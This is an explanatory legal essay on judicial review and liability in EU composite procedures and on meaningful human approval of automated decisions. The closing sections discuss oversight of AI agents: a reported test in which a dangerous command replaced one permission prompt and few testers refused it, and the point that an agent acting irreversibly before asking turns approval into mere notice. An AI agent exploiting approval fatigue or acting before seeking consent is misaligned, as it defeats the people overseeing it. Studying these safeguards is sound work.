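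Two smaller repairs would not require a new Treaty. Joint boards of national and EU officials could hear complaints under both national and EU law, although someone would then have to review the boards. EU legislation could also regulate the national stages in more detail, so that their rules became EU law. Brito Bastos warns that the EU has no legal basis for harmonising national administrative law as a whole. For a single procedure, however, detailed legislation looks like the most practical repair. Adding one sentence to the fish-farm regulation to require authorities to hear affected municipalities would close the gap in his example.

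### How the Fininvest litigation ended

The dispute over Berlusconi's stake in Banca Mediolanum could have tested this argument. Berlusconi and Fininvest claimed that the Bank of Italy's proposal was void under Italian law. After the 2018 ruling, the Consiglio di Stato dismissed their case for lack of jurisdiction, so only the General Court could hear the complaint.

Magliari (2022), in *Composite procedures and judicial protection*, thought that the General Court could review the final decision against national law, including procedural law, which is the opposite of Brito Bastos's view. Magliari inferred this from the 2018 ruling, which had described the type of national action and the nature of the claimants' arguments as immaterial. But that passage seems to be about which actions national courts must refuse to hear. It is weak support for a power that the EU courts had denied having for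 decades, and Eliantonio also reads the ruling as limited to errors of EU law.

The General Court dismissed the action on 11 May 2022, in case T-913/16, without deciding the point. It refused to consider the arguments about the national stage because they came too late. The claimants had gone to court in December 2016 but added these arguments only after the 2018 ruling. The General Court's rules allow a new argument only if it rests on law or facts that came to light during the case. The judges reasoned that a preliminary ruling only declares what the law has always meant, so the claimants should have known the law from the beginning.

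Magliari calls this a "Pilate's judgment", after the Roman governor who washed his hands of a case. He objects that some preliminary rulings change the law, and that the primacy of EU law comes from one, *Costa v ENEL*. He also regrets that the General Court left another complaint unanswered. The ECB has to apply certain Italian laws, but the EU courts cannot decide whether those laws comply with Italy's constitution, and they cannot refer the question to the Italian constitutional court.

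His first objection is convincing. Italy's highest administrative court was unsure enough about jurisdiction to ask the Court of Justice, so it was harsh to expect the claimants to have known the answer two years earlier. A cautious claimant should now include any complaint about the national stage of the decision in the EU action from the start, even while pursuing it in the national courts.

Berlusconi and Fininvest appealed in July 2022, and Berlusconi's five heirs continued his appeal after his death. The ECB argued that they had nothing left to gain, because Berlusconi's legal rehabilitation in 2018 had allowed him to apply for approval again. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Fininvest v ECB and Others* (2024). The rehabilitation took effect only from 2018 and left the ECB's decision in place, whereas an annulment would treat that decision as if it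 had never existed.

On 19 September 2024 the Court of Justice reversed the General Court's judgment and annulled the ECB's decision, because Berlusconi had only kept a stake he already held. He had acquired it before the EU rules on which the ECB relied were transposed, according to the Court's press release, *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024).

Nogueira's law-firm note, *The Berlusconi Case Round N°2*, describes this judgment as the end of the litigation. The claimants won on a ground that would have succeeded even if the Bank of Italy had obeyed every rule of Italian procedure. The judgment therefore does not settle the disagreement between Brito Bastos and Magliari.

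### A national judgment that comes after the EU decision

If the national act binds the EU body, as in *Borelli*, a national court can review the act under its own law. However, the EU body may take the final decision before the court rules, and the deadline for challenging that decision will usually have passed by the time the court does so.

The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Jeanningros* in 2020. It held that the national case must continue, and that the EU authority should revoke its decision if the national court finds the preparatory act invalid. Eliantonio points out that the Court did not explain what claimants can do if the Commission refuses. They might be able to sue it for failing to act, but no court has confirmed this. The Commission may not even know about the judgment, because national courts have no formal way to inform it. A duty to notify the Commission would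 easily fix that part of the problem.

Claimants may also choose the wrong court, because it is not always clear how much discretion the EU body has. Eliantonio notes that discretion can concern the content of a decision, its form, the assessment of facts or whether to act at all. She asks what happens to national time limits if the EU courts eventually decide that a national court should have heard the case.

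### Steps taken by another member state

Horizontal procedures involve member states, which are legal equals, so each country's courts have traditionally reviewed only that country's authorities. Member states must also normally assume that the others comply with EU law. As a result, someone penalised in one country because of a mistake made in another may have to litigate abroad. The Court of Justice has relaxed this approach in two tax cases.

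The first is the 2017 case *Berlioz* (C-682/15), which *Tracing an Unfinished Arc* (Csatlós, 2026) summarises. A tax authority had ordered a company to supply information that another member state wanted, and fined it for not complying. The Court held that the company's right to an effective remedy required the judges hearing its challenge to the fine to review the order too. The judges check the foreign request only briefly, asking whether it sufficiently links the information to the taxpayer, any third parties and the tax purpose. They can find it unlawful only if that link is manifestly lacking. The foreign authority must give enough reasons for the judges to check this.

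A year later, the Court of Justice held in *Donnellan* (C-34/17) that the Irish tax authority could refuse another state's request to collect a fine that the person concerned had not known about. Csatlós regards this as a form of review of the other state's procedure, since the refusal depends on how that state treated the person.

These rulings spare people some litigation abroad but leave much unresolved. The review extends only to breaches of EU law, so a foreign authority's breach of its own national law is not reviewed here either. Eliantonio thinks a court could at most refuse to apply the foreign act in the case before it, not annul it for everyone. Courts in both countries might also examine the same request and disagree.

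The Court of Justice took a different approach to visas in 2020, in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* One member state had refused a visa because another had objected. The Court held that judges in the refusing state could review the refusal, but not whether the objection was justified. The applicant had to challenge the objection in the state that had raised it, so applicants may need lawyers in both countries.

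Eliantonio suggests that the difference lies in discretion, although the Court did not say so. A tax authority has little choice about how to answer a request for information, whereas a state has wide discretion over whether to object to a visa. If she is right, discretion in a horizontal procedure divides the case between two countries, even though an EU body's discretion brings the whole case before the EU courts. She finds the division logical because the states are equals and neither takes responsibility for the other's choices. It is still a poor result for the applicant, who may learn which court to use only after that court's deadline has passed.

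It is unclear whether *Berlioz* and *Donnellan* apply outside taxation. A "horizontal" reference, in which a court in one state puts a question to a court in another, would help in both kinds of case, but only legislators could create it.

### Decisions that begin in a shared database

In the tax cases, one authority sent another a request. With a shared database, authorities can use each other's information without requesting it. Police and border guards across Europe enter alerts about people and objects in the Schengen Information System, which the authorities of all participating states can consult. An officer's alert in one country can lead another country to remove someone from its territory.

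Eliantonio calls such procedures "silently triangular". They begin and end with national authorities, but an EU agency, eu-LISA, runs the central system in between. The existing rules fit them badly because the *Berlusconi* ruling applies where an EU body takes the final decision, and *Berlioz* concerned two states with no EU body between them.

The EU's part is easier to see in RAPEX, an alert system for dangerous consumer products. A member state reports a product, the Commission validates the report and passes it on, and other states may then ban the product. Yet in *Malagutti* and *Bowland*, two cases about allegedly incorrect alerts, the EU courts treated the EU as merely passing on information for which the reporting state was responsible. In the later *Funke* case, the Court of Justice indicated that courts in the reporting state must at least be able to review the alert. This gives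 the manufacturer a way to challenge it. No other state had yet acted on the alert in *Funke*, but if one banned the product, the manufacturer might need to bring a second case there.

Holding the reporting state responsible for the accuracy of an alert makes sense because that state has the evidence. But an accurate alert can still cause harm if another authority applies it to the wrong person, as in the benefits example.

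Csatlós argues that digital systems are making these problems worse. By 2023 the Internal Market Information System, through which national authorities cooperate on matters such as professional qualifications, had handled about 585,000 exchanges. Csatlós is more concerned about systems that also select and rank the information they carry. Automated screening may largely determine the outcome of a case, although the law treats it as a technical operation, not a decision. Csatlós calls this "invisible decision-making", because the person affected cannot tell which act or authority to challenge. An outdated entry can also spread quickly through the whole procedure, while each court sees only part of that procedure.

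This is mainly a legal analysis of what could go wrong. For automated screening, Csatlós points to litigation that may arise from ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, rather than to a series of decided cases. Still, it is plausible that errors spread quickly, since such databases are designed to share data fast.

Csatlós proposes several changes. Authorities should tell people which data sources and automated steps contributed to a decision, without necessarily publishing the algorithm. Legislation should specify who is responsible for data quality, for the automated processing and for the final decision. Courts should be able to examine how the system works, with expert help or under restricted access if necessary, and to review any automated step that materially influenced the outcome.

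This last power matters most, because information about an automated step is of limited use to someone who cannot challenge that step. But even with all the repairs, a claimant would not know which country's court to use if one state supplied the data and another made the decision. That would require a separate rule on jurisdiction.

### Hybrid bodies and physical acts

Some bodies are neither national nor fully part of the EU. When member states disagree about whether to recognise each other's approval of a medicine, the dispute first goes to a coordination group with one representative from each state. The Commission and the European Medicines Agency attend as observers. Eliantonio argues that the group is neither an EU body whose acts the EU courts can review nor a national authority whose acts a national court can review. The European Competition Network, through which the Commission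 and national competition authorities share information and allocate cases, poses a similar problem because it has no legal personality.

A preliminary reference does not easily close the gap in review of hybrid bodies, since national courts can use it to question only the acts of EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The legislature could close the gap by giving a hybrid body legal personality and naming the court that reviews it. Until then, claimants can challenge only the decision that an ordinary authority later bases on the body's work.

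Physical acts, such as searching offices, sealing account books, seizing documents and interviewing migrants, raise a different difficulty because they may leave no formal decision to challenge. The difficulty grows when national and EU officials work side by side. In Eliantonio's example, inspectors from the ECB and a national authority examine a bank together, and their actions are so intertwined that attributing them to one authority or the other is nearly impossible. Joint operations involving Frontex, the EU's border agency, raise similar questions.

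Suppose a national authority penalises the bank after such an inspection, and the bank argues in a national court that the search was unlawful. If the judges suspect that the ECB's inspectors were at fault, they should refer the question to the Court of Justice. But the Court might reject it as inadmissible if nobody can identify what those inspectors did. If the national judges review the whole search, they risk ruling on EU conduct that only the Court of Justice may declare invalid. If the ECB imposes the penalty instead, the EU courts have no way to ask a national court about the national inspectors, and it is uncertain whether a national court would accept a separate claim.

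Eliantonio would ideally let one court, probably the one that reviews the final act, examine the entire chain. The judges could then decide whether the search was lawful without first separating the inspectors' contributions. This would still do little for a bank if the inspectors found nothing and imposed no penalty, because there would be no decision to annul. The bank's remaining interest would be in compensation for any damage.

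## Compensation when several EU and national bodies contributed to one harm

A claimant can sue the EU for damages even when there is no decision to annul, for example after a leak or a search. But the claimant has to prove that an EU body caused the harm, which is difficult if a national authority also took part. The Court of Justice made this easier in three judgments, one in March 2024 and two on 18 December 2025. They concern two EU agencies that support national authorities, Europol (policing) and Frontex (borders).

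### Why shared conduct defeats a claim

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) restates the three conditions for obtaining compensation from the EU outside a contract:

1. An EU body committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals.
2. The claimant suffered actual damage.
3. There is a direct causal link between the breach and the damage.

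Whether a breach is serious depends largely on how much discretion the body had. If the body had a real choice, the breach is serious only if it manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion, but if the rule left it little or no choice, simply breaking the rule may be enough.

The causal condition is stricter than the but-for test, because the breach must also be the "determining cause" of the damage. The EU does not have to compensate for every remote consequence of an unlawful act. When two bodies contributed to a harm, each can argue that the other's conduct was the determining cause.

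A court can examine the conditions in any order and dismiss the claim as soon as one of them fails. A claimant can therefore lose for lack of causation without getting a ruling on whether the agency broke the law.

The division between EU and national courts makes this worse, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Gran Sala)* (2024), its judgment in *Kočner v Europol*. Suppose a confidential file leaks from either an EU office or a national one, and nothing shows which. An EU court would find no proof against the EU office, and a national court would find none against the national office. The victim would get nothing even though one of the offices leaked the file, and both courts might have applied the rules correctly.

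### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability solves part of this problem. If several parties wrongfully caused the same damage, each owes the victim the whole compensation. The victim can claim from any of them, but only until fully compensated. A party that has paid can then recover shares from the others through what is called recourse.

Suppose the family in the benefits example lost 10,000 euros and a court held the city 70% and the lookup company 30% responsible. With joint and several liability, the family could collect all 10,000 euros from the company, which could then recover 7,000 from the city. If each party owed only its own share, the family would collect 7,000 euros from the city and 3,000 from the company. The difference matters most if one of them cannot pay. If the company were bankrupt, joint and several liability would require the city to cover the missing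 3,000 euros. Otherwise, the family would lose that money.

This rule usually still requires the victim to prove that each defendant did something wrong. It helps a family that knows two parties were at fault, but not someone who, as in *Kočner*, knows only that one of two parties was.

### The leaked phone data in Kočner v Europol

After the murder of the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová, in February 2018, Slovakia's National Crime Agency asked Europol for help. In October the agency gave Europol two mobile phones that allegedly belonged to Marián Kočner, a businessman. Europol extracted the data, and on 23 October one of its employees brought it from The Hague to the Slovak investigators on an encrypted hard disk and gave them the password. From then on, both Europol and the Slovak authorities held the data. From May 2019 the Slovak press and several websites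 published material from the phones, including transcripts of intimate messages between Kočner and his girlfriend.

Kočner sought 100,000 euros from Europol in two claims of 50,000 euros each, according to the court record in *CJEU Case C-755/21 P / Judgment* (2024), published by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. One claim concerned the phone data, and the other concerned a Europol report that linked his name to "mafia lists".

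The General Court dismissed both claims in September 2021. On the phone data, it found that Kočner had not shown that the leak came from Europol. Kočner had relied on the preamble to the Europol Regulation, according to which a victim may not know whether Europol or a member state caused the damage, and both should therefore be jointly and severally liable. The court replied that a preamble is not binding and that the regulation's articles contain no such rule.

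The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. The relevant article entitles the victim to compensation "either" from Europol or from the member state where the event that caused the damage occurred. This could mean that the victim must sue whichever body was at fault or may choose between them. A preamble cannot contradict an article, but it can show which of two possible meanings the legislature intended, and here it clearly supported the reading that favours the victim.

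The Court found further support in the next paragraph of the same article, which allows Europol's Management Board to settle disputes between Europol and member states about "ultimate responsibility" for compensation. There would be little reason for such a power if each body only ever paid for its own mistakes. The Court concluded that compensation works in two stages:

1. The victim sues either Europol in the EU courts or the member state in its national courts. The victim must prove that unlawful data processing took place during their cooperation and caused damage, but need not prove which of them was responsible.
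2. Once the victim has received compensation, Europol and the member state can ask the Management Board to decide who should finally bear the cost. The board decides by a two-thirds majority of its members, and the EU courts can review its decision.

Europol argued that it had taken appropriate security measures and had never held the phone data in decrypted, readable form, but neither argument defeated the claim. The Court left Europol free to raise such points before the Management Board, where they could affect how the cost was finally divided but not Kočner's compensation.

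The Court of Justice of the European Union also found the breach serious enough, because the regulation gave the two bodies no discretion over whether to protect people from unlawful disclosure. It added that police usually process such data without the knowledge of the people concerned, who therefore cannot prevent a leak.

A defendant can still escape liability by proving that the damage had nothing to do with the cooperation. The claim about the mafia lists failed for a similar reason. Press articles from 2005, 2012 and 2017 had linked Kočner to the mafia before Europol wrote its report in January 2019, so the report could not have been the source of that description.

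The Court of Justice of the European Union awarded Kočner 2,000 euros over the phone data, an amount it set on grounds of equity, without a calculation. He had claimed 100,000 euros, and the award was so much lower partly because his second claim had failed. The General Court had also limited the first claim to the message transcripts, since Kočner had no evidence that anyone had disclosed the photographs he complained about. The Court of Justice ordered each side to pay its own costs, so he may well have spent more on the case than he won.

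Europol objected that joint and several liability normally presupposes more than one wrongdoer. That is the usual rule, and the judgment means that a body may have to pay for a leak it did not cause. But Europol and the Slovak police can each investigate their own copy of the data, while Kočner could investigate neither. It makes sense to compensate the victim first and leave the question of fault to the bodies that can investigate it. The second stage is weaker because Europol's own board decides a dispute to which Europol is a party, although review by the EU courts makes this less worrying.

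### The coordinator's duty to verify in WS v Frontex

In the second case, the claimants knew which bodies had taken part and roughly what each had done. Their difficulty was that the agency described its role as mere support.

A Syrian Kurdish family, two parents and four children, arrived on the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. Five days later, at a reception centre, they said they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October, Greece flew them to Türkiye in a joint return operation that Frontex coordinated. They later fled to Iraq because they feared Türkiye would send them back to Syria.

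The family first complained to Frontex's fundamental rights officer in January 2017. The Greek police investigated but refused to share their report because it was confidential, and the officer closed the file in October 2020. The family then sued Frontex for about 96,000 euros in material damage and 40,000 euros in non-material damage, such as the anguish of the flight. They argued that Greece had never adopted a decision to return them and that Frontex should have noticed.

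The General Court dismissed the action in 2023 because it saw no direct causal link between Frontex's conduct and any damage from the return. It reasoned that only member states can decide who receives asylum and who must leave, and that Frontex provided only technical and operational support. The court reached this conclusion regardless of whether Greece had adopted a return decision.

On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reasoning. Under the Frontex regulation then in force, a joint return operation could include only people subject to an enforceable, written return decision. Frontex also had to protect fundamental rights, including non-refoulement, the ban on returning people to a country where they face persecution. The Court concluded that Frontex must verify that a return decision exists for every person a member state wants to include.

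This does not allow Frontex to judge whether the decision is right. Frontex had argued that a duty to check would intrude on the powers of the member states, but the Court held that verifying that a decision exists is unconnected with examining its merits. The distinction seems sound, because a coordinator can ask for a decision that names the right person without rehearing the asylum case.

Frontex also argued that the duty of sincere cooperation required it to trust national documents unless it had specific reasons to doubt them. The Court did not need to decide how far such trust can go. Before the flight, Greece had sent Frontex only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show whether anyone had ordered their return. Even if Frontex was entitled to presume the list was accurate, it could not infer from it that return decisions existed. An agency that relies on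 a document from an earlier step therefore has to check that the document covers the point in question.

Although the family succeeded on this point, the Court left causation to the General Court, stressing that a breach of the duty to verify would not necessarily have caused all or part of the damage. If Greece had adopted written return decisions, for example, a proper check would presumably not have kept the family off the flight. The General Court had not established whether such decisions existed.

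The judgment also dealt with the family's treatment on the flight, for which the General Court had held the host state, Greece, solely responsible. The regulation made the host state liable for damage caused by members of the border guard teams, who act on its instructions. The Court of Justice held that this did not exclude Frontex's liability for failures by its own departments or staff. Frontex drew up the operational plan, and its coordinating officer monitored how the plan was carried out and could give the host state an opinion on its instructions. Frontex's executive director had to suspend or end an operation if there were serious or persistent violations of fundamental rights. A failure to use these powers might have contributed to the harm, even if someone else gave the orders on the aircraft.

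### Whether the victims' own choices broke the causal link

The family also sought compensation for losses after the flight, including rent and furniture in Türkiye and the cost of travelling to Iraq. The Turkish authorities had given them a permit to travel to one town, but they settled in another. The General Court attributed the losses to the family's own choices.

The Court of Justice confirmed that a victim's act can break the causal link if it becomes the determining cause of the damage, but held that judges must consider the circumstances in which the victim acted. They can expect fully rational decisions from businesses with experience of managing risk, but not from a family that has fled its country and faces unforeseeable dangers.

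The test is whether the decision was a reasonable response to the situation, even if it was not the only possible one. The General Court had not examined the family's vulnerability or the risk that Türkiye would send them back to Syria, so it could not simply describe their flight to Iraq as a choice. The Court of Justice likewise found that the family's option to complain to Frontex without a lawyer did not by itself rule out compensation for their lawyers' fees.

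This part of the judgment matters for any harm that develops over several steps, because victims usually have to react before they know who was at fault. If every reaction broke the causal link, the party responsible for the first step could avoid paying for most of what followed. The reasonableness test is still open to argument, and a court might find that only some of the family's decisions meet it.

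### Evidence in the agency's hands in Hamoudi v Frontex

Alaa Hamoudi, another Syrian, had difficulty at an earlier step because he could not prove that he had been present at the events he described. He says that he landed on the Greek island of Samos with a group of 22 people on 28 April 2020 to seek asylum. He says the local police confiscated their phones, drove them to the beach and forced them back out to sea, where the Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. Lawyers and human rights groups call this a pushback. Hamoudi also says that a Frontex surveillance aircraft flew over the scene. Two Frontex operations were under way in the area at the time.

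He claimed 500,000 euros from Frontex on modest evidence. He submitted his own witness statement, an article by the investigative outlet Bellingcat with two videos, and four screenshots from those videos (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). He also asked the General Court to hold a hearing and to order Frontex to produce documents. In December 2023 the General Court dismissed the action because the evidence did not conclusively show that he had been present, and it did not act on his requests for documents.

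A claimant must normally provide conclusive proof of the damage, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges must adapt this rule if such proof would be excessively difficult or impossible to provide. *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, gives two reasons for adapting it in this case. People are highly vulnerable during a pushback and can hardly collect evidence, while Frontex probably has relevant information because its work includes collecting operational data. Requiring conclusive proof could therefore give the agency "de facto immunity".

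Such a claimant need only provide prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that supports the claim unless something else disproves it. The evidence must be "sufficiently detailed, specific and consistent", and the Court found that Hamoudi's statement and the article met this standard. The General Court then had a duty to investigate, which included obtaining all relevant information from Frontex.

Frontex had argued that a court should not use its powers of inquiry to fill gaps in a claimant's evidence. That principle is reasonable when both sides can collect evidence, but it works badly when the gaps exist because one side holds the records. *The Luxembourg Showdown*, a commentary on the two Frontex judgments, likewise attributes the adapted burden of proof to the imbalance of power between migrants and the agency.

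The solution depends on the agency having made records. Hamoudi relied on a leaked report by the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF. He said it showed that Frontex had moved its aircraft to avoid witnessing incidents in the Aegean, and that its officers had failed to report other incidents for fear of retaliation by the host state. If that is right, an order to produce documents may yield little. The prima facie standard would then matter more than the order, because a court could still weigh Hamoudi's evidence against the agency's silence.

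### How far the rulings reach

*Kočner* offers victims the most but has the narrowest legal basis. The Court derived joint and several liability from an article of the Europol Regulation on unlawful data processing, which it described as an exception to the general rules. The article does not cover all of Europol's activities and does not apply to other agencies.

A few months before that judgment, *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime* (de Coninck, 2023) called for clarity on joint responsibility when EU agencies and member states violate human rights together, citing both the *Kočner* and the *WS* disputes. The Court of Justice of the European Union has provided that clarity only for Europol. In *WS*, it repeated that joint and several liability departs from the general principles of EU liability, but did not decide whether such liability applies to Frontex because the family had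 raised the point too late. Their original application argued only that Frontex was liable for its own staff and Greece for its officials, which the Court regarded as a different claim from one that would make Frontex pay for both.

Even a claimant who raises joint and several liability in time may benefit from it less than Kočner did. The Court remarked in *WS* that such liability concerns how much someone must pay once a court has recognised them as jointly responsible for the damage. On that view, a claimant would first have to prove that Frontex was at fault, whereas Kočner did not have to prove that Europol was.

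*Hamoudi* could apply more widely because it rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The bank that ECB and national inspectors searched together could not rely on *Kočner* if no legislation made the two authorities jointly and severally liable. It could argue from *Hamoudi* that the ECB should disclose its inspection records, which might show who did what. But a bank with staff and lawyers on the premises is hardly vulnerable, and a court might well expect it to have kept notes. After *WS*, it would also have to show that it had responded to the search as rationally as an experienced business should.

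Neither of the December 2025 judgments awarded compensation. The Court of Justice sent both claims back to the General Court, instructing it in *WS* to take account of Frontex's duties and in *Hamoudi* to investigate properly. By then, the Syrian family had received money only from Greece, which had agreed to pay 75,000 euros in damages, or 12,500 each, to settle a separate case before the European Court of Human Rights. If the General Court finds Frontex liable, it may have to work out which of the family's losses that settlement already covers.

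## What a human approval changes

The city in the benefits example can reply to the family that a caseworker approved the notice. The strength of that reply depends on what the caseworker could have done. When the Commission endorsed a scheme for a failing bank, it had to defend the scheme as its own because it had the power to change it. That rule is fair for an institution that can hire more staff, but it would be harsh for an employee who sees only a summary and a button. The caseworker's approval can bind the city in law, but the caseworker should be blamed only if they had a reasonable chance to find the error and stop it.

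### Five conditions for a real decision

Five conditions for such a chance recur in law and research, although no single rule lists everything it requires. They are information, time, competence, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

An approver's ability to catch errors depends on what the chain shows them and when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later tool call. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the request only notifies the user. Approvers also need enough time because, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, decisions can reach a reviewer faster than anyone could check them. Under guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a reviewer must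 have the competence and authority to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Penalties are easier to overlook, because an employee with full authority to refuse may still face extra work or scrutiny for doing so. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used. A recruiting director told them that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Busy people will learn to approve if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written justification.

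| Condition | The caseworker in the benefits example |
|---|---|
| Information | Mostly missing: the summary left out the record and the birth date, though the caseworker could have opened the file |
| Time | Missing if the workload dictated the 20 seconds, but not if the caseworker simply hurried |
| Competence | Probably enough for benefits law, but perhaps not for knowing where the agents tend to fail |
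| Authority to refuse | Present on paper, since the notice needed the caseworker's approval |
| No penalty for refusing | Depends on the city's targets and on what it demands from someone who refuses |

The first row matters most. Even a diligent caseworker might have opened the income record, seen that its figures matched the agent's calculation and approved the notice. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026) describes a similar mistake in office software, where a reviewer confirms that an answer matches its source without asking whether the source is still accurate. Here the record was accurate but belonged to someone else. The caseworker needed to know to check whose record it was, and nothing in the summary indicated this.

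The person who approved may still bear some fault. If the city had warned its staff about namesakes and given them time to open files, a 20-second approval would be careless. Without the warning and the time, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the approval step.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Under EU data protection law, the rules for a decision depend partly on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.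 An organisation avoids these restrictions if it can show that a human decided, so it has a reason to put a person in the chain even if that person can't do anything useful there.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to intervene, and the woman went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether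 the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA did that automatically. The score also affected the applicant significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

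The Court's most practical argument was about what would happen if the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and avoided it by treating the score itself as a decision.

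The SCHUFA ruling differs from the way EU courts treat preparatory acts in administrative law. In *Berlusconi*, the deciding factor was the ECB's legal power to depart from a draft. The bank in SCHUFA was equally free to ignore the score, but the CJEU looked at what lenders actually do with such scores. That test is harder to apply, but also much harder to evade by giving someone a power they never use.

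In its judgment, the court applied the requirement that processing be solely automated to the score, not to the loan refusal. Having a bank employee sign every refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22 if the bank still follows the score. For that, the employee would have to weigh the score against other evidence and sometimes reach a different result.

### How much reliance is enough

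The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. "Almost all cases" was enough, but a lender that follows the score in 70% of cases might argue that its staff make the decisions. A percentage is also a poor measure by itself, because careful reviewers of an accurate system and careless reviewers of an inaccurate one will both agree with nearly every output. Knowing what reviewers do when the system is wrong would be more informative.

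*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws a more usable test from rulings by national courts and data protection authorities. Under this test, human review is rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. One of the disputes behind the test concerned drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the deactivations, but the judges considered the staff's role little more than symbolic.

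Mike also argues that several automated steps can together fall under Article 22, even if none would alone, when their overall effect on someone's livelihood, credit or benefits is large enough. This would suit chains of agents, since an organisation could not avoid Article 22 by splitting one decision into many small operations. But this is Mike's reading of the cases, and the SCHUFA judgment concerned a single score.

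In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the affected person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the automated process used their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must let a court or supervisory authority weigh its interests against the person's. Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether this right applies only to decisions under Article 22. In countries whose courts limit it this way, a token approval could deprive the person of the explanation as well as the other safeguards.

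The family in the benefits example would have a decent argument that the assessment agent had already made the decision, especially if the city's caseworkers approve nearly every notice. Their case differs from SCHUFA, where the Court stressed that three parties were involved. Here the city both ran the assessment and sent the notice, so it could not claim not to know how its own system worked. Winning might also bring the family less than they hope, because national law can authorise automated benefit decisions. Biber describes the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, which has automated decisions on several kinds of social assistance, and warns that the databases behind such systems may hold insufficient or incorrect information. But even an authorised system must let people give their side and challenge the result. If the family had been able to explain that the income was not theirs before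 the payments stopped, they would probably have kept their flat.

Long before SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled against officials who had relied on someone else's flag. In a speech on automated decision-making, the EU judge Biltgen (2024) recalled a case about two foreign nationals married to EU citizens. Germany had entered alerts against them in the Schengen Information System without stating the reason there. Spain refused them entry or a visa because of the alerts, and in 2006 the Court held that it should first have verified whether they posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. The Spanish decisions were made by human officials who had the authority to decide otherwise, but they had not investigated before refusing.

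### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 22 asks after the event whether a person really decided. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of the system beforehand. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, it will require providers to build those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the city's chain would be one. The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

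- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A summary without the birth date would make the third item difficult, and the family's lawyer could use that against the vendor. The list covers information, competence and authority quite well, but it does not mention time or penalties for refusing. The deployer mostly controls both, and its own duties include choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

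Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list, where normally at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A city could comply by having people monitor the system and reverse its mistakes, if they can do so in time.

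The item on automation bias is the weakest. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on machines, but people can know they do this and keep doing it.

### Whether approvers catch errors

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, raised this problem before AI agents were common. His 2022 review covered 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that the oversight would work before they adopted an algorithm. Later tests of people supervising agents give his argument considerable support.

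The largest of these tests comes from Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in the outcome. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in its coding agent. To compare the check with human review, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An earlier engineering post from the company, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this approval fatigue.

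The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose in a disaster, so developers protecting their own projects would presumably do better. Still, they would have to do much better than 13.6% for the result to be reassuring.

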